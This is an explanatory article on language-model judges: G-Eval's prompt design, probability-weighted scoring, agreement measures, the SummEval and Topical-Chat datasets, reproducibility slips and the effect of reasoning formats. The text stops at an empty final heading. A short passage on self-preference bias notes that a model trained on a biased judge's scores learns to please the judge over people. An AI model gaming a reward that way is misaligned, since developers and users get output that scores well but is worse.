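# How prompt design and task complexity affect scores from language-model judges, and how G-Eval tries to make them more reliable

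## What a language-model judge does and how its scores are tested

A language-model judge is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, that receives a text with instructions and returns a score or verdict on it. The text is usually another language model's output, such as a summary or a chatbot's reply. Researchers use judges to compare models, and companies use them to check the output of their products. The practice is commonly called "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. A judge's score depends not only on the text but also on the wording of the instructions, the rating scale and the kind of task, so it means little until someone has compared the judge with human raters.

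### Why people use judges

Human raters remain the standard, but they are slow. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) reports that rating just 100 summaries per model can take weeks, and that the work is expensive because only experts are suitable. A language-model judge costs far less. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) ran its experiments on a standard set of 1,600 summaries for about $3.20, and estimates that human evaluation would cost ten to twenty times as much, or up to about $64. That estimate is almost certainly too low. *SummEval* (2020), the study that produced the set, paid crowd workers an average of $12 an hour, and at that wage $64 covers only twelve seconds of one person's time per summary.

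Before language models were used as judges, researchers who could not afford human raters scored text by counting words. ROUGE, the usual measure for summaries, counts the word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary. Word overlap works tolerably when there is one right answer but badly in conversation, where many replies can be right. In *USR*, a study of how to score dialogue, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) used the ten most common tokens in their dataset (". i the , that a to it is of") as the reply to everything. That string beat a trained dialogue model by 3.6 points on a word-overlap score.

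One problem with judging news summaries by their similarity to reference summaries is that the references can be mediocre. The experts in SummEval gave the references 3.26 out of 5 for coherence, because many were bullet points pasted together. The first three sentences of the article, copied unchanged, got 4.16. In *G-Eval*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) found that three versions of ROUGE had average rank correlations with human ratings of only 0.17 to 0.21, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order throughout. Their judging method, also called G-Eval, reached 0.51 with GPT-4.

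### The parts of a judge prompt

A prompt is the text that a user sends to the model. A short one for judging summaries might run as follows:

> Below are a news article and a summary of it. Rate the summary for coherence.
>
> Coherence means that the sentences fit together into a single account. A score of 5 means each sentence follows naturally from the last, 3 means one or two sentences do not follow, and 1 means the sentences have no visible connection.
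>
> Steps: (1) Find the main points of the article. (2) Check whether the summary presents them in a sensible order. (3) Choose a score.
>
> Article: […] Summary: […]
>
> Reply with only a whole number from 1 to 5.

The opening line is the task description. It names the criterion, the single quality being judged, which here is coherence. The second paragraph is the rubric, which defines the criterion and explains what the scores mean. The evaluation steps that follow are a numbered procedure for the judge. The article and summary are the item, and the last line sets the output format. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) divides the prompt into four parts, because it counts the criterion and rubric as one and treats the steps as optional. Only the item changes from one summary to the next, so a badly worded rubric affects every score.

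This is a pointwise prompt, meaning that the judge scores one text by itself. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two texts and picks the better one. The pairwise prompt in *PopAlign* (2024), a paper on training models, has the judge write its own answer to the user's question, compare both candidates with it, and then choose one of five verdicts, from "A is significantly better" through a tie to "B is significantly better". Pairwise judges don't have to decide what a score of 3 means. But their verdicts don't show how good either text is, since the better of two bad answers still wins, and the order of the texts can sway the verdict. Pairwise judging also takes more work, since sixteen summaries of one article need 16 pointwise scores or 120 pairwise comparisons.

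### Tokens, probabilities and temperature

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A single digit is normally one token. At each step, the model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one and appends it to the text, then the model computes the probabilities again.

Suppose that at the end of the prompt above the model assigns probability 0.10 to the token "2", 0.50 to "3" and 0.40 to "4". These probabilities are the judge's score distribution for this summary. The most likely score is 3, while the mean is 3.3. A user who sees only the printed digit can't see this difference.

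Temperature controls how the software picks. It raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same, so the same prompt returns a 3 about half the time and a 4 about 40% of the time. At T = 0.5 the three probabilities become 0.02, 0.60 and 0.38. As T approaches 0, the judge returns a 3 almost every time. A low temperature therefore makes a judge look more consistent without changing the model's original probabilities.

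Some providers do not disclose token probabilities. Researchers can instead estimate them by sending the same prompt many times at temperature 1 and counting the answers, as Liu and colleagues did with GPT-4, using 20 samples per item. When a judge writes out reasoning before its score, the probabilities for the score depend on that reasoning, which may differ on a second run.

### Measuring agreement with people

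Testing a judge against human ratings of the same texts is called meta-evaluation. Different measures of agreement can give opposite impressions of the same judge. The table shows ratings of five invented summaries, on a scale from 1 to 7, by people and by three invented judges.

| | People | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Summary 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
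| Summary 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Summary 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Summary 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Pearson correlation | | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Spearman correlation | | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Kendall correlation | | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Bias | | +1.0 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Mean absolute error | | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Cohen's kappa (5 or more is a pass) | | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. For human ratings x and judge scores y, with means x̄ and ȳ, it is

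r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²].

Spearman correlation is the same formula applied to ranks instead of scores. Judge C puts the summaries in exactly the human order but with uneven gaps, so its Spearman value is 1 and its Pearson value slightly less. Kendall correlation looks at pairs of items: it takes the number of pairs that both sides put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the number of pairs. Judge B reverses two of the ten pairs, which gives (8 − 2)/10 = 0.60. (Tied scores call for a correction, and with whole-number scores ties are common.)

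Judge A scores every summary one point too high, yet all three correlations are perfect. A constant error disappears when the formula subtracts the mean. It does show up in the bias, which is the average signed difference between judge scores and human ratings. This error doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know which of two systems writes better summaries, but if someone uses Judge A to report that a system averages 5 out of 7, that average is one point too high.

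Bias can also be zero when a judge makes many errors, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Judge B scores two of the five summaries too high and two too low, and its bias is zero. For this reason, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) reports bias together with mean absolute error, which is the average size of the errors regardless of direction.

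Cohen's kappa measures agreement between verdicts in categories, such as pass and fail, and corrects for agreement expected by chance. If 90% of a set of answers are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 90% of the time without distinguishing good answers from bad. Kappa is (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e). Here p_o is the share of answers on which people and the judge give the same verdict, and p_e is the share on which they would do so by luck alone, given how often each side passes an answer. A judge that passes everything has a kappa of 0. In the table, people pass two of the five summaries and Judge A passes three. They agree on four, so p_o is 0.8. Chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, so kappa is 0.32/0.52, or about 0.62.

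Kappa would be a poor choice on the full seven-point scale because it counts all disagreements equally, whatever their size. Judge A's ranking is perfect, but it never gives the same score as the human, so its kappa on this scale falls to −0.19, which is below chance. Mehri and Eskenazi used correlation instead of kappa because a 4 should count as closer to a 5 than to a 1. Krippendorff's alpha also takes distance into account, works with any number of raters, and, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Unlike correlation, alpha is lowered by a constant error, and Judge A's is 0.80.

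Accuracy doesn't show which kind of error a pass-or-fail judge makes. Judges A and C each get one verdict wrong, so both are 80% accurate, but A passes a summary that people fail, and C fails one that people pass. Leniency, the share of a judge's errors that are wrongful passes, is 100% for A and 0% for C. Two other rates measure accuracy separately on good and bad items. The true-pass rate is the share of good items that the judge passes (2 of 2 for A, 1 of 2 for C), and the true-fail rate is the share of bad items that it fails (2 of 3 for A, 3 of 3 for C).

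### The same answer and the right answer

These measures all test validity, which is whether the judge gives the right answer, using human ratings as a proxy for the right answer. Reliability is whether the judge gives the same answer again, and it can be tested without human ratings. Repeat agreement is how often the judge gives the same verdict when sent an identical prompt twice. Prompt sensitivity is how much its scores change when the instructions change but the judged text stays the same.

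*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends establishing that a judge is reliable before comparing its scores with people's. This order makes sense because a judge whose scores are mostly noise cannot agree well with anyone. The paper uses a measure from educational testing, the share of variation in estimated quality that reflects real differences between texts rather than measurement error, and sets 0.7 as the minimum.

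A judge can be consistent without being accurate. For example, a pairwise judge that always picks whichever answer comes first would give the same verdict on every repeated run, but its verdicts would be worthless. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) uses this example and reports a milder form of the problem, in which judges with a severe bias towards one position had consistency above 0.95 across repeated runs.

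*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges by making small edits to texts. Some edits altered the quality being judged and others altered only the style, and human annotators confirmed which were which. A valid judge should change its verdict after the first kind of edit and keep it after the second. Judges that scored 0.945 for keeping their verdicts after style edits scored only 0.319 for changing them after quality edits. Much of a judge's apparent steadiness may therefore be insensitivity to changes in the text.

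### The two datasets behind most of the numbers

Human ratings raise the same questions of reliability, which is worth keeping in mind with the two datasets that recur in research on G-Eval.

SummEval consists of 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries each. Five crowd workers and three experts who had written on summarization scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria: coherence (the summary builds from sentence to sentence), consistency (it contains only statements that the article supports), fluency (the individual sentences are well formed) and relevance (it selects the important content). Fabbri and colleagues found almost no agreement between the two groups, whose average scores had a Pearson correlation near zero. For example, the experts gave a summary containing the words "camera camera camera" 1.7 for fluency and full marks for consistency, while the crowd gave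 it middling scores on all four criteria.

In the first round, the experts agreed with each other less than the crowd workers did, with an alpha of 0.41 against 0.49. The experts then reviewed their largest disagreements while seeing each other's scores, and their alpha rose to 0.71. Some of that rise must come from experts moving toward each other's scores rather than agreeing independently, a risk that Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge. The expert scores are still the better standard, and Fabbri and colleagues used only those when they tested ROUGE and other metrics.

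The version of Topical-Chat that researchers use to test judges comes from Mehri and Eskenazi. It has 60 conversations with six candidate replies each, and three dialogue researchers rated all 360 replies. They scored whether a reply uses a given fact as 0 or 1, how natural or interesting it is from 1 to 3, and its overall quality from 1 to 5. The average correlation between two raters ranged from 0.49 for naturalness to 0.72 for overall quality. Later work generally uses four of the rated qualities, which it calls naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness.

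Both datasets are old, and their texts are easier to tell apart than the output of current models. The SummEval systems date from 2017 to 2019. In Topical-Chat, four of the six replies come from one small model under different settings and two from people. The human replies were rated 4.25 and 4.80 for overall quality, and the model's replies 2.29 to 2.76. A judge that could only tell human writing from a weak model's output would still correlate well with these ratings, so a high correlation doesn't guarantee that a judge can tell two good answers apart.

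A correlation on either dataset also depends on the level at which it is computed, and figures from different levels cannot be compared. For SummEval, Chiang and Lee distinguish a dataset-level correlation, computed over all 1,600 pairs of scores at once, from a document-level correlation, computed over the 16 summaries of each article and then averaged across the 100 articles. Other studies average each system's scores before correlating them, which removes most of the noise and raises the correlations. Mehri and Eskenazi's own automatic metric had a Spearman correlation with human ratings of 0.42 for individual Topical-Chat replies and 1.0 across systems.

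### How often anyone checks

In *Order in the Evaluation Court*, Yang and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,334 papers on generating text and found that 679 used a language-model judge, of which 254 (37%) compared the judge with human ratings. They drew these papers from a set of 14,171 published at four conferences between 2020 and 2025, using language models to extract the evaluation methods and checking the extraction by hand on 110 papers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff write that fewer than 8% of language-generation studies that use a judge validate it against human judgement, but this figure, which comes from Yang and colleagues, is the share of all 3,334 papers, most of which never used a judge.

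Somewhat more than a third of the papers that used a language-model judge tested it, so the validity of the scores in most of them is unknown. Some could have tested the judge with little extra work, since 433 papers collected both judge scores and human ratings, but 179 of those never compared the two. Judges are now more common than human evaluation, appearing in 46% of the 2025 papers compared with 43%. In the papers that compared judge scores with human ratings, average correlations ranged from 0.47 to 0.71 for overall quality, depending on the coefficient, and from 0.35 to 0.54 for coherence.

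## How G-Eval turns a rubric into a score

G-Eval is a pointwise method that scores one criterion at a time and needs no training or reference summary. A person writes the task description and the rubric, and a language model adds the evaluation steps. The judge then gives a score, which the software refines using the judge's probabilities. The paper's main example is a prompt for judging the coherence of news summaries. Liu and colleagues compared their judge with human ratings on SummEval, Topical-Chat and a third dataset.

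### Building the coherence prompt

A person writes the opening of the prompt, which describes the judge's task of rating one summary of a news article on one metric. It also includes a request to keep the document open while reviewing, which makes sense only for a human rater.

The rubric follows under the heading "Evaluation Criteria". It defines coherence, scored from 1 to 5, as "the collective quality of all sentences" and borrows a passage from the Document Understanding Conferences, a series of competitions in automatic summarization. According to that passage, a good summary builds from sentence to sentence instead of heaping up related information. The rubric does not describe what separates a 2 from a 3 or a 4.

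G-Eval uses a task description and a rubric in place of the reference summaries that ROUGE needs, so a new task requires only a new description and rubric.

To get the evaluation steps, the researchers add the line "Evaluation Steps:" to the end of the prompt and let the model continue the text. They do this because some criteria need more guidance than a definition gives, and writing that guidance by hand for every task takes time. They call the technique auto chain-of-thought (auto-CoT). The name is a little misleading, because in ordinary chain-of-thought prompting a model reasons about a specific problem, while here it writes the steps before it is given any article or summary. It writes them once per criterion, so all 1,600 summaries in SummEval are scored with the same coherence steps.

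The software then joins the description, the rubric, the steps, the article and the summary. Shortened and paraphrased, the finished prompt looks like this:

> You will get one summary of a news article. Rate it on one metric. […]
>
> Evaluation Criteria: Coherence (1-5), the collective quality of all sentences. […]
>
> Evaluation Steps: (1) Read the article and find its main topic and key points. (2) Compare the summary with the article. Does it cover the topic and key points, in a clear and logical order? (3) Give a coherence score from 1 to 5.
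>
> Source Text: [article] Summary: [summary]
>
> Evaluation Form (scores ONLY): Coherence:

The second step is a questionable one. Whether a summary covers the key points is a matter of relevance, which SummEval rates separately. A judge that follows the step faithfully would take coherence marks off a well-organised summary that leaves out the main point. The third step only repeats the scale. (Whether such steps improve the scores at all is a separate question, and in Liu and colleagues' own test the difference was small.)

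The prompt's last line stops after "Coherence:", leaving only the score to fill in. The most likely next token is therefore a digit, and the software can read the score and its probabilities from that position. This format leaves the judge no room to write any reasoning before the score.

Liu and colleagues saw two problems with using the judge's digit as the score. On some tasks the judge gives nearly everything the same score, such as a 3. It also tends to answer in whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, so many summaries tie. G-Eval therefore reports the probability-weighted score, the mean of the judge's score distribution. In the paper's illustration, a summary of a football story gets 2.59.

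### The contrast with GPTScore

GPTScore, a slightly older method that Liu and colleagues used as a baseline, also relies on a language model's probabilities, but on those of different tokens. It puts the instructions and the article in the prompt and then computes how likely the model would have been to write this particular summary. In symbols, GPTScore is based on

p(summary | instructions, article),

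while G-Eval is based on

p(score | instructions, steps, article, summary).

GPTScore relies on a model assigning higher probability to better text. This is plausible for fluency, since garbled sentences are improbable, but a rare name or unusual phrase can also lower a summary's probability without making the summary worse. In G-Eval, the summary is part of the input, so the probability of its wording does not directly affect the score, and the judge can apply whatever rubric the prompt contains.

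This argument for G-Eval is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker. When both methods used the same GPT-3.5 model on SummEval, GPTScore had a higher average Spearman correlation with human ratings than G-Eval (0.417 against 0.401). G-Eval's correlation was higher by 0.02 or less on coherence, fluency and relevance, but much lower on consistency (0.386 against 0.449). G-Eval clearly outperformed GPTScore only with GPT-4 as the judge.

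### Results in 2023

The table gives the average Spearman correlations that Liu and colleagues report. UniEval, the strongest earlier method, is a much smaller model that evaluates a text by answering questions about it. QAGS, the third dataset, consists of news summaries with human ratings of factual consistency.

| | SummEval | Topical-Chat | QAGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval | 0.474 | 0.417 | 0.575 |
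| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.401 | 0.585 | 0.461 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.514 | 0.588 | 0.611 |

With GPT-4, G-Eval had the highest average on all three datasets. With GPT-3.5, it did worse than UniEval on both sets of summaries, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as the method. The GPT-4 version's lead over UniEval was uneven. On coherence, the criterion in the running example, the figures were 0.582 for G-Eval and 0.575 for UniEval.

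Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to score each summary from 1 to 5 on each criterion without giving it a task description, rubric or steps. The correlation with human ratings fell from 0.582 to 0.513 for coherence, and by 0.06 to 0.09 for the other three criteria. The full prompt helped, but GPT-4's scores without it still correlated with human ratings about as well as UniEval's did on average.

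All of these figures are history, since they describe two models from 2022 and 2023.

### A preference for model-written summaries

Liu and colleagues worried that a language model might favour text written by language models. To test this, they used a dataset in which freelance writers had summarized news articles and annotators had compared these summaries with GPT-3.5's. They split the pairs into three groups by whether the annotators preferred the human summary, preferred the GPT-3.5 summary or found the two equally good. They then scored every summary using G-Eval with GPT-4.

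The GPT-3.5 summaries got the higher average score in all three groups, including the one where people preferred the human summaries. The judge did score human summaries higher where people liked them better, but not by enough to reverse the order. The gap was small, with all six averages between 3.75 and 4 on the five-point scale.

Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that the summaries were hard to tell apart, as the annotators barely agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07). The other is that a model may apply the same quality criteria when it judges text as when it writes it.

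The low agreement between annotators weakens the finding but does not fully explain it. If their preferences were mostly noise, the three groups would contain summaries of similar quality. That would explain why the judge leaned the same way in each group, but not why it leaned towards GPT-3.5. This experiment cannot show whether GPT-4 favours GPT-3.5's style or the GPT-3.5 summaries were slightly better in ways the annotators could not agree on.

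The difference matters most when developers use a judge's scores as the reward in training. If the judge is biased, the model being trained learns to produce text that the judge scores highly instead of text that people prefer, a risk that Liu and colleagues point out.

### Slips in the prompts

The published prompts contain several mistakes. One is in the diagram of the method in Liu and colleagues' May 2023 preprint, where the third coherence step gives the scale as 1 to 10, "where 1 is the lowest and 5 is the highest". The preprint's appendix has the correct scale, and the conference version corrects the diagram. If the model did write the faulty line, it shows that automatically generated steps can contradict the rubric, and every item then gets the contradictory instructions.

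A similar problem remains in the conference version's prompt for engagingness, meaning how interesting a chatbot's reply is. The last step requires a brief explanation of the rating, but the form below it specifies scores only, so a judge cannot follow both instructions. The prompt for detecting factual errors is missing a verb in its main question. It also has no evaluation steps and ends with a yes-or-no question instead of a numerical scale, so it is hardly an example of the method described in the rest of the paper.

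Since G-Eval generates steps only once per criterion, reading them before use takes a few minutes. Anyone who adopts the method should do so.

The most consequential mistake is in the fluency prompt. Chiang and Lee found that the released prompt uses a scale from 1 to 3, while SummEval's human raters used 1 to 5, and that its rubric also differs from theirs. *Fusion-Eval* (2023), which combines language-model judges with other metrics, also gives the range of G-Eval's fluency scores as 1 to 3. A three-point scale can still put summaries in roughly the right order, so most of the error doesn't show up in a rank correlation.

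*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) used G-Eval's original outputs to compare the judge's most frequent score for each summary with the score that most experts gave. All three experts gave the same fluency score to 1,191 of the 1,600 summaries, and G-Eval matched them on 1.1% of these. This is probably because G-Eval's fluency scale stops at 3, so it could not match the experts when all three gave a 5.

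G-Eval's scores also often differed from the experts' on the other criteria, though less than for fluency. Where the experts were unanimous, G-Eval matched them on 30.5% of summaries for consistency, 22.4% for relevance and 16.5% for coherence. Picking one of five scores at random would match 20% of the time. G-Eval's scores do correlate with people's ratings, but the correlations measure agreement on the order of the summaries, so the scores should not be read as the ratings that people would have given.

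### Numbers that could not be recomputed

Chiang and Lee also tried to reproduce the correlations for GPT-4. They computed them from the GPT-4 responses that Liu and colleagues had released along with their code, and described the results as "quite different" from the paper's. They also found that the released fluency responses came from a prompt without evaluation steps, while the prompts for the other three criteria included them.

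The table compares the Kendall correlations on SummEval in the preprint, in Chiang and Lee's recomputation and in the conference version of December 2023.

| | Preprint | Recomputed | Conference version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.457 | 0.463 | 0.457 |
| Consistency | 0.425 | 0.419 | 0.425 |
| Fluency | 0.378 | 0.457 | 0.455 |
| Relevance | 0.433 | 0.409 | 0.433 |

On this measure, the only large discrepancy is in fluency, and the conference version's new fluency figure is very close to the recomputed one. The other differences are 0.024 or less, which would not change anyone's view of the method, though recomputing from the same responses should give identical figures.

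G-Eval's headline figure of 0.514 is probably a little too low. It is supposed to be the average of four Spearman correlations, but the four in the preprint average 0.523. The conference version raises the fluency correlation from 0.455 to 0.506, which brings the average to 0.536, but still reports 0.514. Small differences between 0.514 and a rival method's score therefore mean very little.

Nobody can repeat the dialogue experiment exactly, because Liu and colleagues released the full set of prompts only for SummEval. Chiang and Lee had to write their own prompts for Topical-Chat, as did *Fusion-Eval*.

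### What "G-Eval" means in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use G-Eval, or at least its name. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents it in nearly its original form, with generated steps and a probability-weighted score. It adds a final step, dividing the score by the maximum, supposedly to put it on a scale from 0 to 1. But if the original scale runs from 1 to 5, the lowest possible result is 0.2, so a reader who assumes the lowest is 0 will think bad texts are better than they are.

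*Towards the Holographic Characteristic of LLMs for Efficient Short-text Generation* (2026) also stays close to the original. It joins the instructions, the generated steps, the dialogue and the reply into one prompt and asks for a score from 1 to 5 on informativeness, coherence and humanness. Its appendix calls this "human evaluation", although a model gives the scores.

Other studies change more. *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?* (2026) bases its judge on G-Eval and uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score 6,000 replies per model on four criteria. The judge also sees a human agent's reply as guidance, and it runs at temperature 0 to keep the scores stable. *STELLAR-E* (2026), a system for generating and testing evaluation data, has a "Custom G-Eval" with a scale from 1 to 10, a temperature of 0 and a separate run for each criterion. (The last of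 these is not really a change, since the original prompts already rate one metric at a time.)

In G-Eval's original design, Liu and colleagues sampled 20 answers for each item. At a temperature of 0, those answers would be practically the same, so the judge would return a single whole number unless the provider disclosed token probabilities. Such scores would bring back the ties that G-Eval was meant to remove.

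*STELLAR-E* also treats a score of 8 or more as satisfactory. This cutoff depends on the scores' values and not just their ranking, and the original G-Eval agreed least with the experts on those values. Readers would need to know how people rate the texts that get an 8 before trusting the cutoff.

*Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (Maram, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) departs furthest from the original method. It describes a system that rewrites product reviews to match a user's style, and its main evidence that the system works is a 9% to 12% rise in "G-Eval" over an earlier system. "G-Eval" here is a single score from Gemma-3-27B, a model anyone can download, which compares the generated review with the one the user wrote, whereas the original method needed no reference text. The score may be useful, but the human ratings from 2023 don't validate it,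 because the model, prompt and task are all different.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the averaging without the steps to judge the work of AI agents, such as the record of everything an agent did to complete a programming task. The criteria are written by hand, and the final score is the average of 20 possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. In comparisons between two attempts, a judge that returned only its most likely score gave both the same score 26.7% of the time, whereas the averaged scores produced no ties.

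Some current research on judges uses neither G-Eval's evaluation steps nor its probability-weighted scoring. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) runs 17 open-weight judges on SummEval with a short prompt that contains the rubric and a request for one number. The software takes the first whole number from 1 to 5 in the reply as the score.

### Comparisons with newer evaluators

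It is hard to say how far newer methods have overtaken G-Eval, because their developers often compare them with other methods instead. *Check-Eval* (2024), which has a model judge texts against a checklist, does report a comparison with G-Eval. Its Spearman correlation for consistency on SummEval is 0.605, against 0.507 for G-Eval. But the G-Eval figure dates from 2023, so the difference could come from the model or other parts of the set-up as well as the checklist.

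Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cite G-Eval in *AutoMetrics* but leave it out of their main comparison. Their system generates several criteria for a new task, adds existing metrics and uses fewer than 100 human ratings to weight each one. On a set of product descriptions, with Qwen3-32B as the judge, it reached a Kendall correlation of 0.382. A plain judge with the original human instructions reached 0.272, with a large uncertainty of plus or minus 0.13. The result suggests that a few dozen human ratings can help more than further work on the prompt, but it doesn't show how G-Eval would have done with the same model. Kwok and colleagues also compare their method with a plain judge.

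Rerunning the original G-Eval would not settle the matter either, because an updated model may give different scores for the same prompt, a limitation Liu and colleagues acknowledged. *OpeNLGauge* (2025) points out that companies withdraw closed models or change them without saying how, which makes any metric built on them hard to reproduce. It offers an evaluator built on open-weight models instead.

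## Evaluation steps and explanations: whether they improve scores

G-Eval includes model-written evaluation steps in the prompt and has the judge give only a score, without an explanation. Researchers have tested both choices, but their results are easy to confuse because "chain-of-thought" has three different meanings in this literature.

### Three meanings of chain-of-thought

The evaluation steps in a G-Eval prompt are the same for every summary, though Liu and colleagues call them a chain of thought.

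Having the judge reason before it scores is closer to the usual meaning of "chain of thought". For example, the judge might write that a summary's third sentence repeats the first and that its last sentence mentions a player who hasn't been introduced, and then give the summary a 2. The score comes after this reasoning and can depend on it.

An explanation written after the score cannot affect that score, even if its sentences are the same as those of an explanation written before. The request for an explanation can still affect the score, because it is in the prompt.

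The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Evaluation steps lengthen the prompt, but the judge still writes a single digit. Reasoning before the score adds perhaps a hundred tokens per item. An explanation after the score adds almost no computation if the software stops the model as soon as it has given the score.

### G-Eval's own test of its steps

Liu and colleagues removed the evaluation steps from their GPT-4 prompts and scored SummEval again. The average Spearman correlation with the expert ratings fell from 0.514 to 0.500. The correlation for fluency fell most, from 0.455 to 0.403, while those for the other three criteria fell by between 0.009 and 0.018. Liu and colleagues concluded that the steps give the judge useful context and guidance.

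The fluency result is doubtful because Chiang and Lee found that the released fluency responses came from a prompt without steps. Those responses had a Kendall correlation of 0.457, higher than both of the preprint's figures (0.378 with steps and 0.334 without). Some files or labels must have been mixed up, and the released data can't show whether steps help with fluency.

On the other three criteria, the average gain from the steps is 0.014. Chiang and Lee doubted that differences of this size were statistically significant, so they ran their own experiment to check.

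### The same test with GPT-3.5

Chiang and Lee used the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 as the judge on SummEval and Topical-Chat. For each item, they sampled 20 answers at temperature 1 and averaged the scores. They compared prompts with and without evaluation steps, and varied the last lines of the prompt, which tell the judge what to write. The table shows the Pearson correlations with the SummEval experts' scores, computed over the whole dataset.

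| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, score only (G-Eval) | 0.450 | 0.370 | 0.319 | 0.403 |
| No steps, score only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 |
| No steps, free answer | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 |
| No steps, score then explanation | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 |
| No steps, analysis then score | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 |

Chiang and Lee compared two prompts using Williams's test, which is designed for two correlations that share a variable. The judge scores from both prompts are correlated with the same human ratings and with each other, so a test that treated the two correlations as independent would be wrong.

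Comparing the first two rows shows that the steps raised the correlation for coherence, consistency and relevance and lowered it for fluency. All four differences were significant. Chiang and Lee observe that generated steps often just paraphrase the rubric. The fluency steps, for example, are to read the summary, evaluate its fluency from 1 to 5, and provide the rating. It isn't surprising that such steps failed to help, but it is unclear why they lowered the correlation.

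On Topical-Chat, the steps made no significant difference to naturalness, coherence or engagingness. For groundedness (whether a reply uses the given fact), the correlation fell from 0.358 to 0.311, which Chiang and Lee call a drastic decrease. But when they computed the correlation separately for each conversation and averaged the results, it rose from 0.666 to 0.685. The steps looked somewhat more useful when the judge also had to explain its score afterwards. Three of the four correlations then rose by 0.03 to 0.05, while the one for groundedness fell by 0.025.

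The output format mattered more than the steps. When GPT-3.5 analysed the summary first, its correlation for coherence was 0.635, compared with 0.344 for the score alone. This also beat the 0.581 that Chiang and Lee calculated from the released GPT-4 responses, although GPT-4 stayed ahead on the other three criteria. (The analysis-first figures for Topical-Chat are less trustworthy, since the paper prints the same numbers for two different ways of computing the correlation.)

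Analysis also seems to make the judge follow its rubric more closely, which is a drawback if the rubric is wrong. Chiang and Lee found that G-Eval's original fluency prompt, which had a mistaken three-point scale and different criteria, significantly lowered the correlation with human ratings when the judge analysed first. They therefore advise giving the judge the same instructions the human raters had.

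### Why an explanation after the score might help

Asking for an explanation after the score raised the coherence correlation from 0.344 to 0.557. The judge gave the score before writing the explanation, so the improvement must come from the request in the prompt.

Chiang and Lee guess, but did not test, that a model that has to explain its rating tends to choose one that is easy to explain, and that ratings close to human ones are easier to explain. This is possible, since asking for an explanation can shift the probability of every score. But their free-answer results suggest a simpler cause for part of the improvement.

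The free-answer prompt replaces the "scores ONLY" form with a question, such as how coherent the summary is on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-3.5 still mostly answered with a bare number, but the correlations rose on seven of the eight criteria across the two datasets. For consistency and fluency on SummEval, they were at least as high as when the prompt asked for an explanation, so dropping the score-only form was enough. For coherence and relevance, asking for an explanation raised the correlations by a further 0.10 and 0.19, so the guess may be right there.

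Even this comparison has a possible confound. The free-answer question for coherence repeats part of the rubric, how well the sentences fit together, just before the judge answers, and that may help by itself. A better test of the guess would be to ask for something irrelevant after the score, such as the topic of the article. If the correlations rose just as much, explaining would not be the cause of the improvement.

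### Temperature and personas

Chiang and Lee repeated the SummEval experiment at lower temperatures, and also with a persona added to the start of the prompt. One persona was a professional and careful human evaluator, and the other was a helpful, polite and honest AI assistant. The table shows the average of the four Pearson correlations for each format. Only the score-only prompt includes evaluation steps.

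| | Score only | Score then explanation | Analysis then score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0 | 0.386 | 0.498 | 0.523 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.318 | 0.473 | 0.472 |
| Temperature 0.3 | 0.293 | 0.485 | 0.446 |
| Human-evaluator persona | 0.292 | 0.473 | 0.497 |
| AI-assistant persona | 0.278 | 0.486 | 0.493 |

Both formats with an explanation outperformed the score alone in every row. Chiang and Lee also conclude that both are more robust to temperature, but the averages support this only for the explanation after the score. When the temperature fell from 1.0 to 0.3, the average for the analysis-first format dropped by 0.077, not much less than the 0.093 drop for the score-only format. Part of the drop may come from the number of samples, which was 20 per item at temperature 1.0 and 5 in the other rows.

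A low temperature probably hurts the score-only format because it brings back the ties that averaging removes. It is less clear why it did not hurt the explanation-after format.

The paper does not give the temperature for the persona runs, so the estimated effect of a persona depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Compared with the row for temperature 1.0, a persona lowered the score-only format's average correlation by about 0.10. Compared with the row for 0.7, which used the same number of samples as the persona runs, the drop was 0.03 to 0.04. The smaller figure is probably more accurate. Neither persona lowered the average of the other two formats compared with the 0.7 row. One of those results is suspect, though, because all four correlations for the human-evaluator persona with an explanation after the score are identical to those at temperature 0.7 without a persona, so someone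 may have copied the row.

### Reasoning in newer judges

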